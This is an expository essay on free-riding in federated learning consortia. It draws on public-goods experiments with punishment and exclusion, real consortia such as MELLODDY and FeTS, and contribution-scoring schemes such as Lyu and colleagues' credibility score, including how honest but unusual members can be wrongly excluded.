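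Players punished free-riders even though they had to pay to do so. In ten groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds, players contributed an average of 38% of their tokens without punishment and 85% with it. In the final round, they contributed 16% and 91%. Players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points. That many points would cut a lone defector's earnings from 44 tokens to about 14, less than the 32 they could have earned by giving. In other sessions, the experimenters reshuffled 24 players into new groups every round, so punishers could hardly expect to benefit if a free-rider later gave more. Punishment still raised contributions from 19% to 58%.

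These penalties work like fines, and the free-rider keeps its share of the common project. Other experiments took that share away.

### Expulsion by vote

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) put students at Brown University into groups of 16 for 15 rounds. Each student received 10 experimental dollars per round, and every dollar put into the common project paid 0.2 dollars to each member. If everyone contributed everything, each student would earn 32 dollars a round, but a student who kept all 10 dollars while the others contributed everything would earn 40.

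Without expulsion, contributions fell from 67% in the first round to 8% in the last, even though players could see exactly what everyone else had given. A consortium that only published a ranking of its members might also fail to sustain contributions.

In the expulsion version, players voted after every round except the last. Anyone who received votes from at least half the group moved permanently to a second group, where members had only 5 dollars a round and soon stopped contributing. Expelled players therefore lost most of their income. Each person who had voted for a successful expulsion paid 25 cents.

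New players contributed 87% in the first round, before the group had expelled anyone. The remaining members then gave 90% to 94% until round 14. When the same people played again, every remaining member gave everything in rounds 10 to 13.

The groups used expulsion sparingly, removing an average of between 1.25 and 4.5 of their 16 members. Groups whose players had already experienced the rule expelled fewer. A few people voted against high contributors, but these votes never reached the required majority. The groups expelled only the lowest contributor or the two lowest together. Votes that fell short of a majority worked as warnings, and players who received them usually gave more in the next round.

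Average earnings were higher in every game with expulsion than in any game without it, even counting the expelled players. But contributions fell sharply in the last round, when there were no more votes on expulsion. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suspect that the constant threat of expulsion kept members from learning to trust one another, since cooperation declines much less at the end of experiments in which players can talk.

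Expulsion does more damage in a small group. *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2005) reports an experiment with 16 groups of six students in Bonn, who played ten rounds with expulsion and ten without. Each player had 10 tokens per round, and each token put into the project paid 0.6 tokens to every member. Expelled players kept their 10 tokens but received nothing from the project. If all six members contributed everything, each earned 36 tokens, and losing one contributor would reduce this to 30.

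The groups expelled members anyway, removing 33 of the 96 participants. Four of these expulsions came after the final round, when they could no longer affect anyone's earnings. The remaining players contributed more than 80% after the first few rounds. If the expelled players are counted as contributing nothing, the figure was about 70%, still well above the level without expulsion. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues, who published the study in 2010, reported that expulsion significantly raised contributions except in the first and last rounds and had a positive net effect on earnings.

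A consortium of six that lost two members in this way would probably consider the project a failure, even if the other four contributed more than before. The drug companies or hospitals it lost might hold data that no remaining member could replace, whereas students' tokens are interchangeable.

### Excluding the lowest contributor automatically

Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015), in *Excludability*, replaced the vote with a fixed rule. In groups of four, whoever gave the least received nothing from the common project in that round but could take part again in the next. Members who tied for the lowest contribution all lost their share, unless everyone gave the same amount. Each token contributed paid 0.5 to every member with access. The groups played ten rounds, then ten more they hadn't expected.

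The rule raised average contributions from 31% to 88%. Average contributions reached 97% in the last round, when they had collapsed in the groups with voting. The difference probably arose because this rule punished low contributions immediately, even in the last round, and did not depend on future rounds.

In theory, any contribution level, including zero, is an equilibrium under this rule if all players give the same amount, because a player who gives slightly less than the others loses its share and one who gives more gains nothing. The groups nevertheless moved towards the highest contribution.

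Croson and colleagues also compared groups in which the project's output depended on the average contribution, as in the usual token game, with groups in which it depended on the lowest or highest contribution. They tested another version in which the members who kept their access divided the excluded player's share. The table gives average contributions and, in brackets, the group's earnings as a percentage of the maximum.

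| Output depends on | No exclusion | Lowest contributor excluded | Excluded share divided among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 31% (65%) | 88% (83%) | 97% (99%) |
| Lowest contribution | 22% (52%) | 44% (52%) | 77% (72%) |
| Highest contribution | 35% (81%) | 99% (86%) | 94% (75%) |

When output depended on the lowest contribution, exclusion alone had no significant effect. The lowest contributor lost its share, but its contribution still limited everyone else's earnings, and some high contributors gave up after the first round. A consortium could have the same problem if it denied a member access to the model but kept averaging that member's poor updates into it.

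When output depended on the highest contribution, exclusion led nearly everyone to give everything. One full contributor would have been enough, so most of the extra effort was wasted. Federated learning usually falls between this case and the one where output depends on the average contribution, because each addition of data improves the model less. A strict rule is therefore most useful while more data still noticeably improve the model.

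Dividing the excluded player's share among the others helped in two of the three cases, but a consortium can't easily copy this, because refusing one member the model doesn't give the other members anything extra to divide.

Angelovski, Neugebauer and Servatka tested something closer to a graded model reward. They ranked players by contribution and gave higher-ranked players better access to the good. The median contribution was the entire endowment throughout the game. When they assigned ranks at random instead, contributions were significantly lower and declined over time. Unequal access therefore raised contributions only when players could improve their access by giving more.

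Croson and colleagues gave all players in their experiments the same endowment, and they warn that exclusion may work less well when members differ. A rural hospital with 400 scans would lose access in every round, and the large hospitals would only need to contribute slightly more than it did to keep theirs.

### When players punish the wrong people

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the token game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, when a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. In some cities, players punished only those who had given less than themselves, while in others they punished high contributors about as heavily as low ones.

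The table gives the average number of tokens that players contributed out of 20 in six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment did not significantly change contributions in five of the 16 cities. Contributions were lowest where players punished high contributors most (rank correlation −0.90). Herrmann and colleagues think revenge explains much of this punishment. Players who had just been punished were more likely to punish someone who had given at least as much as they had, perhaps guessing that generous members had punished them. Such punishment was also more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms against tax evasion and benefit fraud. These correlations across 16 groups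 of students don't show that a country's institutions caused the behaviour.

The result also raises a doubt about the expulsion votes. Cinyabuguma and colleagues worked at an American university and Maier-Rigaud and colleagues at a German one, and both Boston and Bonn were among the cities where players rarely punished high contributors. A majority requirement should block scattered acts of revenge, but it might not block revenge in a group where it is common. Competitors in a consortium also have a motive that the students lacked, since a firm might want its strongest rival to lose access.

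A much larger experiment confirms that the effect of fines depends on the setting. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once. Groups of 2 to 20 people played up to 30 rounds. The researchers first explored 320 versions of the game, then checked their findings by running 40 new versions with several groups each.

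In the second set, punishment raised average contributions from 74% to 82%, but earnings fell slightly because fines cost both sides money. On a scale where 0 is what people earn when nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn when everyone contributes fully, the average fell from 0.72 to 0.68. The effect varied widely between versions of the game. Punishment reduced earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one version and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

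Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of how punishment affected earnings, and punishment worked best when they could. Its effect also depended on whether players could see one another's earnings, how many rounds they played, and whether their tokens started in the common project or in their own accounts. Many of these features interacted. For example, how much a longer game helped depended on whether players could talk.

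Members of a consortium do communicate, which is encouraging. But Alsobay and colleagues tested fines, and no study described here tested exclusion on a similar scale. Croson and colleagues had only six groups in most of their treatments, and Cinyabuguma and colleagues ran eight sessions. Exclusion looks better than fines in these experiments because it raised earnings as well as contributions, but a larger test might reveal settings where it does harm.

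### Do groups want an exclusion rule?

A consortium writes its own rules, so exclusion can help only if prospective members accept it. *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* (Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger, 2019) reports an experiment in which groups of five chose by majority between the ordinary token game and one in which they could vote to exclude members. They made this choice four times and played five rounds after each. Excluded players kept their own tokens and returned for the next choice.

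Some groups could have the exclusion rule for free, while in others each member had to start every round with 8 tokens instead of 10. Each token contributed to the project returned 0.4 tokens to each of the five members, so if nobody was excluded, the rule was worth its price only if it raised the average contribution by at least 2 tokens.

A substantial share of groups chose the rule, even at that price, and support for it grew as groups gained experience. Contributions were higher under the rule, partly because low contributors left and partly because high contributors kept giving. Groups that chose the rule gave slightly more than groups on which the experimenters imposed it, but the difference was not statistically significant. A consortium whose coordinator sets the terms may therefore do about as well as one whose members vote on them.

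People who voted for the rule gave more than those who voted against it, but only when the rule was in force. Dannenberg and colleagues attribute this to a mix of selfish players and players who are willing to cooperate if others do. The cooperative players give less when they have no protection from free-riders, so a low contribution may reflect caution rather than selfishness.

Solda and Villeval let players vote on whom to exclude and for how long. Cooperation after an excluded player's return depended on the length of the exclusion and on what people believed about the intentions of those who imposed it. A hospital that believes its rivals excluded it to gain an advantage may return less willing to contribute than before.

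### What carries over to firms

In all the experiments where exclusion succeeded, players' contributions were known exactly, excluded players lost something valuable, and everyone knew the rule before playing. The experiments mostly did not vary these features one at a time, so they don't show that each is necessary, though there is some evidence about individual features.

Accuracy is the hardest of the three for a consortium to reproduce. In the laboratory, a computer counts tokens without error and every token is worth the same, whereas a federated learning server has to estimate the value of each update. When Angelovski and colleagues assigned ranks at random, an extreme case of a bad estimate, contributions declined. The rule of Croson and colleagues only requires ranking contributions, which is easier than measuring them exactly, but even the ranking may be uncertain when one hospital's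 data are unusual.

People may also act on information that they can't check. Dannenberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Feinberg, Willer and Schultz in which players excluded low contributors based on notes from the low contributors' former partners. The notes were useful in that experiment, but a firm writing about a competitor might have a reason to lie.

An expelled student at Brown immediately lost about 27 of the 32 dollars that a fully cooperating member earned each round. A firm expelled from a consortium may lose less, because it may keep its latest copy of the model or find a public one that is nearly as good. In an experiment by Davis and Johnson, which Dannenberg and colleagues also describe, players could shut free-riders out of an online chat but not out of the common project. They used this power, but it had little effect on cooperation. Excluding a firm from a consortium's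 meetings would probably have little effect either if the firm still had the model.

The third condition is the easiest for firms to meet, because they can write the rule into a contract before training begins. Advance notice seems to raise contributions. In their first round, before they had seen anyone expelled, the new players at Brown contributed 20 percentage points more than players without an expulsion rule. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* describes a version in which players could expel others only after round 5. Some groups also faced a vote on punishment after round 10, which raised their contributions in the rounds before the vote.

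The students' willingness to punish is less certain to carry over to firms. Fehr and Gächter attribute it to anger at free-riders, which makes a threat believable even when carrying it out harms the punisher. A firm's managers may be angry too, but they have to justify an expulsion to colleagues who care about the lost data. They might also care more than anonymous students about their reputation for enforcing agreements. An automatic rule or a contract makes enforcement depend less on anger or concern for reputation.

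### Who receives the model in practice

The following consortia differ in who may join and what outsiders can get. None provides a controlled test of its access rule, because nobody ran the same project under a different rule.

MELLODDY was a drug research project that ran from 2019 to 2022 with funding from the European Union and the drug industry. Ten of its 17 partners were drug companies, and the others contributed software, computing and research. The companies trained a model that predicts how molecules will behave in laboratory tests. The project's funding agreement named the partners in advance, so a company could not collect the model just by connecting to the server.

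The design also gave companies a reason to bring data. They trained the lower layers of the model together, but each company kept its own upper layers, which used the shared layers to predict the results of its own tests. A company without data could do little with the shared layers alone. This does not fully solve the free-rider problem, because a company with plenty of data could in principle withhold some from joint training and still use it to train its private layers. The project ended in 2022, so there are no future training runs from which to exclude members.

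In September 2025, Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, which offers selected smaller biotechnology firms access to drug discovery models in return for training data. Lilly trained the models on its own research data, which it says cost more than $1 billion to obtain. An outside company hosts the platform, which uses federated learning.

This is an exchange between one very large contributor and many small ones. It resembles the free-access equilibrium in which one member provides most of what is shared, except that Lilly decides who gets in and asks for data in return. Lilly's launch announcement specified no minimum amount of data or test of their quality, so outsiders can't tell from it whether a firm that provides poor data would lose access. Lilly may also benefit in ways unrelated to the data, such as forming relationships with firms whose drugs it might later want to buy. Its willingness to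 share is therefore weak evidence that the data alone make sharing worthwhile.

The AI Structural Biology consortium brings together drug companies that want better predictions of how molecules bind to proteins. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson were early members, and Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex joined in 2025. The companies train OpenFold3, a publicly available model, on their private protein structures. The software company Apheris provides the federated learning system.

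A drug company that stays out of the consortium can still use the public version of OpenFold3, so at most it misses the improvement that the private structures bring. That improvement will matter less if the public version becomes much better. But drug companies hold many structures that no public database contains, and these may be what a company needs for its own targets.

The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative, led by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Intel, came closest to producing a public good. Its largest study used scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites across six continents to train a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare and aggressive brain tumour. The shared model was 33% better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons can target. The researchers planned to release it publicly eventually, which would give hospitals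 that contributed nothing the same access as the contributors.

Seventy-one sites still contributed, which theory based only on access to the model would not predict. But academic hospitals also want publications, and the study's long author list included staff from the participating sites. A project can easily deny authorship to those who contribute nothing. Many doctors also want better treatment for a rare disease wherever the patient lives. The number of participants doesn't measure how serious free-riding was, since nobody knows how many other hospitals had suitable scans and chose to wait for the finished model, or how many scans the participating sites held back.

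### Contracts, fees and admission

In all four cases, organisers decided who could take part before training or before granting access, as in the networks that Kuo and colleagues heard about. Contracts, fees and selective admission can fulfil some of the purposes that withholding and contribution scores serve in theory.

A contract can impose a penalty that does not depend on the value of the model. Suppose that a member saves $c$ by not contributing, that an audit catches a free-rider with probability $q$, and that it wrongly accuses a contributor with probability $f$. A contractual penalty of $P$ makes contributing worthwhile if

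$$(q-f)\,P \ \ge\ c.$$

If audits catch a fifth of free-riders and never wrongly accuse a contributor, the penalty must be at least $5c$. If they also wrongly accuse 5% of contributors, it must be about $6.7c$. Unlike the threat of exclusion, a penalty works in a single training run and with a member that keeps its copy of the model. Firms must still find joining worthwhile, and one that fears mistaken penalties may refuse to sign.

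A court or an arbitrator needs contract terms it can verify. A contract can specify 5,000 scans in an agreed format, with labels from two radiologists, and an auditor can count them. A requirement that the scans be useful to the other members is much harder to specify. A hospital could therefore meet such a contract with 5,000 routine scans and keep its rare cases for itself.

Fees are easier to enforce because everyone can see whether a member has paid. They also allow a firm with little data to get the model without being a free-rider. But if every hospital would rather pay than contribute data, the consortium will have no model unless it can use the fees to buy or label records.

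Two laboratory experiments give some support to selective admission, because letting players choose their partners helped only when the partners could refuse. Cinyabuguma and colleagues describe an experiment by Page, Putterman and Unel in which players ranked one another as future partners. High contributors ended up together, and both contributions and earnings were significantly higher than in fixed groups. In an earlier experiment by Ehrhart and Keser, players could join any group they liked. Free-riders followed the cooperative players from group to group, and cooperation remained low.

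Consortia must judge prospective members mostly on what they could contribute, whereas the players in these experiments had already seen how much the others gave. A bank with ten million records may look like an ideal partner and then use only a tenth of them for training. Admission can keep out organisations with nothing to offer, but the consortium still needs a way to find out what its members do after they join.

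## A credibility score that isolates low contributors

*Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a credibility score that lets a consortium check what members do after they join, by having them test one another without revealing anyone's records. Members rate each other in every round, buy parts of one another's updates with points, and vote out anyone whose score falls too low. The scheme combines graded model rewards with isolation and needs no central server.

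### How members earn credibility

Before joint training starts, each member trains a model on its own data. It also trains a generator, a second model that produces artificial samples resembling those data, with random noise to limit what the samples reveal about any one record. The members then rate one another:

1. Each member sends the others a batch of artificial samples without labels. In a consortium that recognises handwritten digits, these are images that look like digits.
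2. The others label the samples with their own models and return the labels.
3. The sender adds its own labels and treats the most common label for each sample as correct. Another member's raw score is the share of samples on which its label matches.
4. The sender divides each raw score by the sum of the raw scores it has given, so that the results add up to 1.
5. It reports any member whose score is below two thirds of the average. If a majority of members report the same one, the consortium removes it and the rest recalculate.

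If member $i$ sends out $u_i$ samples and member $j$ matches the majority on $m_j$ of them, the credibility that $i$ gives $j$ in a consortium of $n$ members is

$$c_i^j = \frac{m_j/u_i}{\sum_{k \ne i} m_k/u_i}, \qquad \text{with isolation below } \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

Points then determine how much each member can download. A member's sharing level is the number of samples it publishes divided by the number of records it holds. It starts with points equal to this level times the number of model parameters times the number of other members. Each point lets it download one entry of another member's update. In each round, a member divides its points among the others in proportion to their credibility, but no member has to send a larger share of its update than its own sharing level.

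Suppose four members train a model with 100,000 parameters. Each starts with 30,000 points and has a sharing level of 0.1, so it sends a buyer at most 10,000 entries. If one member gives the others credibilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it requests 12,000, 10,500 and 7,500 entries from them. The first two sellers send only 10,000 each, so the buyer receives 27,500 entries and keeps 2,500 points. The seller with the lowest credibility earns the least, so it can buy less in the next round even if it stays in the consortium.

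After each round, members label new samples with their updated models. Each member then updates the scores by adding 0.8 times the new agreement rate to 0.2 times the previous score, and again divides the updated scores by their sum.

### Early results on digit recognition

Lyu and colleagues tested the scheme on images of digits, with 4 to 50 members. They measured fairness as the correlation between members' contributions and the accuracy of their final models. They measured contribution as the accuracy a member could reach alone, combined in some tests with its sharing level.

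On MNIST, the correlation ranged from 0.60 to 0.98 and was highest with four members. For an earlier method that gives everyone similar models, it ranged from −0.97 to 0.30. With 50 members, the best model reached about 98.1% accuracy, compared with 94% to 95% for training alone and 98.6% for a model trained on pooled data. The scheme therefore kept most of the benefit of collaboration, at least for the member with the best model.

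The correlation is weak evidence about incentives because the experimenters fixed each member's contribution. To test for an equilibrium, they would have had to reduce one member's training data while keeping the others' the same, and compare the accuracy that member lost with the cost it saved.

Correlation also ignores how much the rewards differ. Suppose three members could reach 88%, 91% and 94% accuracy alone, and receive models with 97.0%, 97.1% and 97.2% accuracy. The correlation is 1, but the member with the best data gets a model only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the member with the worst.

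Some of the correlation probably arises because each member adds its own complete update to its own copy of the model. Members with better data would then tend to have better models even if everyone had the same credibility score. Lyu and colleagues got higher correlations when members trained alone for ten passes before collaborating, which fits this explanation.

### A threshold that moves with the group

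They chose the threshold of two thirds by trying several values with four honest members. Anything from one third to two thirds of the average worked well. With a lower threshold, a malicious member could stay. A threshold equal to the average ended the collaboration within five rounds, because someone is always below average unless all scores are equal.

Suppose a consortium has five members, and four of them match the majority label 90% of the time. Each of these four sees three partners at 90% and the fifth member at some rate $x$. It reports the fifth member if

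$$x < \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{0.9+0.9+0.9+x}{4}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x < 0.54.$$

A free-rider that guessed among ten digits would match the most common label about 10% of the time, so the others would isolate it at once. But if every member matched only 30% of the time, all would have the same credibility and nobody would be isolated. Even five members who all guessed at random would each match about 36% of the time, because each member's own guess helps decide which label is most common.

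A relative threshold therefore catches members that do much worse than the rest, but it doesn't stop the whole group from contributing little. The earlier theory of free access predicts such low contribution from nearly everyone.

The threshold also rises when a weak member leaves. Suppose the five members match the majority at rates of 90%, 90%, 90%, 50% and 20%. For each of the best three, the other four members average 62.5%. The cutoff is two thirds of that, or 41.7%, so only the member at 20% falls below it. After that member leaves, the average rises to 76.7% and the cutoff to 51.1%. The member at 50% now has to leave too, although its work hasn't changed.

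The right threshold depends on how much members' data differ. In *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020) designed a successor in which a server tests each member's update on its own set of labelled examples. They lowered the threshold to a third of the average when members had different amounts of data, and to a sixth when some had examples of only a few digits. Their system always isolated a single free-rider that uploaded random numbers. But they found these thresholds by trial and error in experiments where they knew who the free-rider was, which a real consortium wouldn't know.

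### When a score makes contributing worthwhile

Whether a score deters free-riding depends on how much contributing improves a member's chance of keeping access. Let $q_H$ be the chance of keeping access for a member that contributes honestly, and $q_F$ the chance for one that fakes a contribution. Contributing costs $c$ and faking costs $g$. As before, access is worth $v$ and the outside option $o$. The two choices give

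$$\text{contributing: } q_H v + (1-q_H)\,o - c, \qquad \text{faking: } q_F v + (1-q_F)\,o - g.$$

Contributing is at least as good if

$$(q_H - q_F)(v-o) \ \ge\ c - g.$$

This condition covers a single decision made before the member receives the model. Over repeated rounds, delayed detection and members' impatience raise the requirement further, as in the earlier conditions.

The table applies it to some invented but plausible cases.

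| Member | Keeps access if it contributes | Keeps access if it fakes | Smallest $v-o$ that makes contributing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical hospital that could only fake crudely | 95% | 10% | $1.2(c-g)$ |
| Typical hospital that could fake well | 95% | 80% | $6.7(c-g)$ |
| Hospital with unusual data that could only fake crudely | 40% | 10% | $3.3(c-g)$ |
| Hospital with unusual data that could fake well | 40% | 80% | No amount is enough |

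In the last row, the hospital is more likely to keep access if it hides its real data, so a more valuable model gives it more reason to cheat. A score can also help by making faking more burdensome. If faking is as burdensome as contributing and doesn't improve members' chances of keeping access, they have no reason to fake.

A similar trade-off appears in *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023), which studies a client who pays a contractor to train a model and can't see how much data the contractor uses. The client pays only if the model does well enough in a test. The smallest payment that makes a large dataset worthwhile is

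$$B = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{\lVert f_2 - f_1 \rVert_{TV}},$$

where $c_2$ and $c_1$ are the costs of a large and a small dataset, and $f_2$ and $f_1$ are the distributions of test results they produce. The denominator, the total variation distance, is the largest gap in pass rates that any rule for passing could create. It is 1 if the two sets of results never overlap and 0 if they are identical.

If contributors and fakers get similar scores, no choice of threshold separates them well, and the consortium needs a better test, such as a longer one. In Saig and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the required payment fell as the client tested the model on more images.

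### What agreement leaves out

Lyu and colleagues assume that all members, even low contributors, follow the protocol, although members may be curious about one another's data. They argue that banks and hospitals will comply because they want a better model and have legal responsibilities. But if members would follow the protocol anyway, a threat of isolation can't change their behaviour, and the threshold only removes honest members with poor data.

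The paper discusses a free-rider that has no data and labels samples at random, which the scheme would catch easily. A large hospital that holds back most of its records is harder to catch. In one of the threshold tests, the four honest members had 150, 437, 833 and 980 images. If the scheme kept all four, as the good results suggest, the largest could probably have trained on only 150 of its images without being isolated.

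The points might still discourage a member from training on less data, but the loss can be small. Suppose that in a consortium of five with sharing levels of 0.1, one member's agreement rate drops from 95% to 85% because it trains on less data. The others then give it a credibility of 0.23 instead of 0.25, and it earns about 8% fewer points in the first round. It can buy somewhat fewer entries in the next round, but it misses only the smallest ones, which matter least.

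Agreement also doesn't measure how much time or money went into a contribution. A hospital that spent years collecting 5,000 scans gets the same score as one that labels the samples equally well with a model it downloaded for free.

The scheme also does not correct for agreement by chance. If every member labelled every image "7", they would all have perfect raw scores. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016), a study of paying workers whose answers match, warns that workers can collude on an uninformative equilibrium that pays each more than honest effort.

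In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) subtract the agreement expected by chance. Their method gives a point if two members' labels for the same sample match. It then compares one member's label for a second sample with the other's label for a third, and deducts a point if those match.

Suppose there are ten equally common digits. Two members who are each right 90% of the time, with independent and evenly spread errors, match about 81% of the time on the same sample and 10% of the time on different samples, so they score 0.71 on average. Two members who always answer "7" match every time in both comparisons, so they score zero. Two who guess at random also score zero on average. A group in which nobody trains would therefore score about zero, whereas the 2019 scheme gives its members equal and apparently acceptable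 scores.

Witt and colleagues prove that honest work earns the highest expected reward if most members are honest and if matching labels, but not mismatched ones, occur more often than chance would predict. The reward must still cover the cost of the work. They also assume that a member either makes the effort or doesn't. A hospital that trains on a tenth of its scans falls between these cases and might still earn most of the reward.

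The sharing level creates a different problem, because members choose it themselves. A hospital that publishes 100 artificial samples has a level of 0.1 if it reports 1,000 records but 0.5 if it reports 200, so reporting less data gives it five times as many starting points. In return, it has to offer others up to half of each update, which may reveal more about its patients but takes hardly any extra work once it has trained.

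### Other ways to score a contribution

In their 2020 variant, Lyu and colleagues kept the labelling test at the start but replaced it during training with a leave-one-out test. Each member sets aside a fifth of its data and measures the accuracy of its updated model on them, with and without another member's update. If these accuracies are $a$ and $a_{-j}$, the score for the round is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-15(x-0.5)}}, \qquad x = \frac{a}{a+a_{-j}}.$$

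This comes closer to measuring usefulness, but the formula barely separates a helpful member from a useless one. A member whose update raises accuracy from 89% to 90% scores 0.51, while one whose update changes nothing scores 0.50. A free-rider that sends harmless updates would therefore keep nearly the same score as an honest member, and the consortium would have to catch it through the initial labelling test or through its points.

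Leave-one-out also undervalues members whose data are alike. If two hospitals have similar scans, removing only one of them barely affects the model, so both score low even if losing both would do serious damage. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) compared several scores in a consortium where one member deliberately mislabelled its data. Two new scores, designed for systems that hide individual updates from the server, identified that member better than leave-one-out did.

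*A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (Xu and Lyu, 2020) instead scores updates by their direction, as the partial-update method described earlier does, so it needs no test data or artificial samples. A member's previous score counts for 95% of its new one, so a single bad round does little harm, but a free-rider also keeps a good reputation for longer. A member whose score falls below a third of an equal share loses access permanently.

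*Fed-Credit* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar comparison to decide how much weight each member's model gets in the average. After every round, it subtracts the lowest score from all the scores, so the lowest-ranked member always gets zero. That member's influence nearly disappears within a few rounds, even if everyone is honest. The loss in accuracy was small in tests with ten members. On unevenly divided CIFAR-10 images with no attackers, accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 68.6% under ordinary averaging. All members still receive the shared model, so the score protects the model from bad updates but gives nobody a reason to contribute.

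| Score | What it measures | Useful members that may score low |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | How often a member's labels match the group's | Those with rare cases |
| Leave-one-out | How much accuracy falls without the member | Those whose data resemble a partner's |
| Accuracy on a server's test data | How well the member's update handles those data | Those with cases the test lacks |
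| Similarity to the combined update | Whether the member moves the model in the same direction as the group | Those with unusual data |

These scores estimate usefulness, and most of them partly measure how typical a member is. None of them measures how many records a member used or what it gave up to use them.

### Honest hospitals that look like free-riders

Suppose four hospitals treat adults and a fifth treats children. When the adult hospitals send out artificial scans resembling those of their own patients, the children's hospital's labels match the majority's on only half of them, and the others vote to isolate it. It can't reverse this by sending out its own samples. If those resemble scans of its young patients, the four adult hospitals may misread them in the same way and outvote its correct labels. Under the scheme's formula, the children's hospital must then give the adult hospitals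 high scores for their mistakes.

The score can lower an honest member's credibility by design. Lyu and colleagues consider this reasonable when the member's data are completely different from everyone else's, because the others would gain little from its updates. In the 2020 variant, they say that a consortium may even isolate an honest member with limited or very different data.

They have a point if each hospital cares only about patients like its own. But if the adult hospitals sometimes treat children, they are voting out the only partner whose data could train their models to do it well. A small hospital may lose access for a similar reason, since the predictions of a model trained on 50 scans will often differ from those of better-trained models.

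The experiments in the 2019 paper don't show how often this would happen. In all three settings, members had data from the same source and differed at most in quantity or sharing level. The paper leaves measuring fairness among members with different kinds of data to future work.

Members near the threshold are more likely to be wrongly isolated by chance. Suppose a hospital with somewhat unusual data has 600 images and a sharing level of 0.1, so it publishes only 60 samples. In a very long test, it would match the majority 60% of the time, which is above the cutoff of about 54% in a consortium of five. With only 60 samples, each partner would find it below the cutoff in about 18% of rounds. It is removed if three of its four partners do so in the same round. If the partners' samples are independent, this happens in about 2% of rounds, so the hospital is more likely than not to lose access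 within 35 rounds, and Lyu and colleagues ran their tests for 100.

A single bad round can isolate even a typical member, because the latest result has so much weight. In the same consortium, a member that usually matches 90% of the time would be isolated after one round at 50%, which a batch of mislabelled scans could cause.

### When one number isn't enough

A member may also improve the model in ways that an accuracy score doesn't capture. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, gave members separate scores for their effects on four properties of the shared model:

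- accuracy, the share of correct predictions;
- reliability, the share of predictions that stay the same when random noise is added to the input;
- resilience, the share of correct predictions that survive small changes designed to cause errors;
- fairness, here meaning that the model assigns a given outcome equally often to a protected group and to everyone else.

The study used census records, photographs and film reviews, with 4 or 20 members. Pejo estimated each member's Shapley value for each property and compared the rankings. With 20 members whose data differed, the correlation between the accuracy ranking and each of the others was between −0.04 and 0.01. With four such members, it ranged from −0.39 to 0.31. On the photographs, accuracy with four members was clearly negatively correlated with both reliability and resilience, so members that helped accuracy tended to make the model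 less reliable and less resilient.

A hospital with an older scanner might be such a member. Its grainy images could add little to the model's accuracy on clean scans but improve it on poor ones. If the consortium scored members only on clean scans, it might isolate the hospital and later find that the model did badly when another member's scanner began to fail.

The near-zero correlations may exaggerate how independent these qualities are. Most of the scores varied a lot, and noisy rankings correlate weakly even when the underlying qualities are related. The result is still a good reason not to treat an accuracy score as a complete measure of a member's value.

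Scores for the other properties can't replace accuracy either. A model that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly reliable and, by this definition, perfectly fair. On the photographs, reliability and resilience were around 0.9 after the first round, when the model had learned little, and fell to between 0.05 and 0.3 as it became more accurate. A free-rider that slowed training might therefore seem to make the model more reliable.

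Keeping every member that passes at least one test would protect specialists, but it would also help free-riders. If a free-rider has a 10% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has a 34% chance of passing at least one. A consortium would do better to choose the few properties it needs and also require a minimum accuracy.

### Probation, appeals and minimum standards

Probation can prevent most isolation caused by bad luck. If the consortium removed a member only after three low rounds in a row, the hospital with a 2% chance of a low result per round would almost never lose access by chance. A free-rider would keep access for two more rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, this raises the smallest $v-o$ that deters free-riding from $1.1c$ to $1.4c$, which seems acceptable for the protection it gives honest members. But probation does little for the children's hospital, whose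 score is low in every round.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) takes a related approach that lets reputations recover. Everyone in a round loses reputation if the round made the model worse and regains some if it succeeded. Honest members who train alongside an attacker lose reputation temporarily, while the attacker keeps appearing in bad rounds. Reputation affects only how likely the server is to select a member, so a mistake doesn't lead to permanent exclusion.

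Other systems try to protect unusual members directly. In *Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare* (2025), each site adjusts a partner's reputation according to how much the partner's update improves the site's own predictions. The system averages these ratings within groups of similar sites and has no fixed exclusion threshold. A children's hospital would then be judged by other children's hospitals, provided that others had joined. *MURIM* (2025) gives more weight to updates that point in rare directions. This helps a hospital with rare cases, but random numbers submitted by a free-rider also point in rare directions, so the system needs a separate check for free-riders.

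*FLARE* (2025) assesses three things separately and then combines them: whether a member's updates improve performance, how much they differ from other members' updates, and how consistently the member takes part. A hospital with unusual patients could offset a poor result on the second with good results on the other two, if the performance test includes patients like its own.

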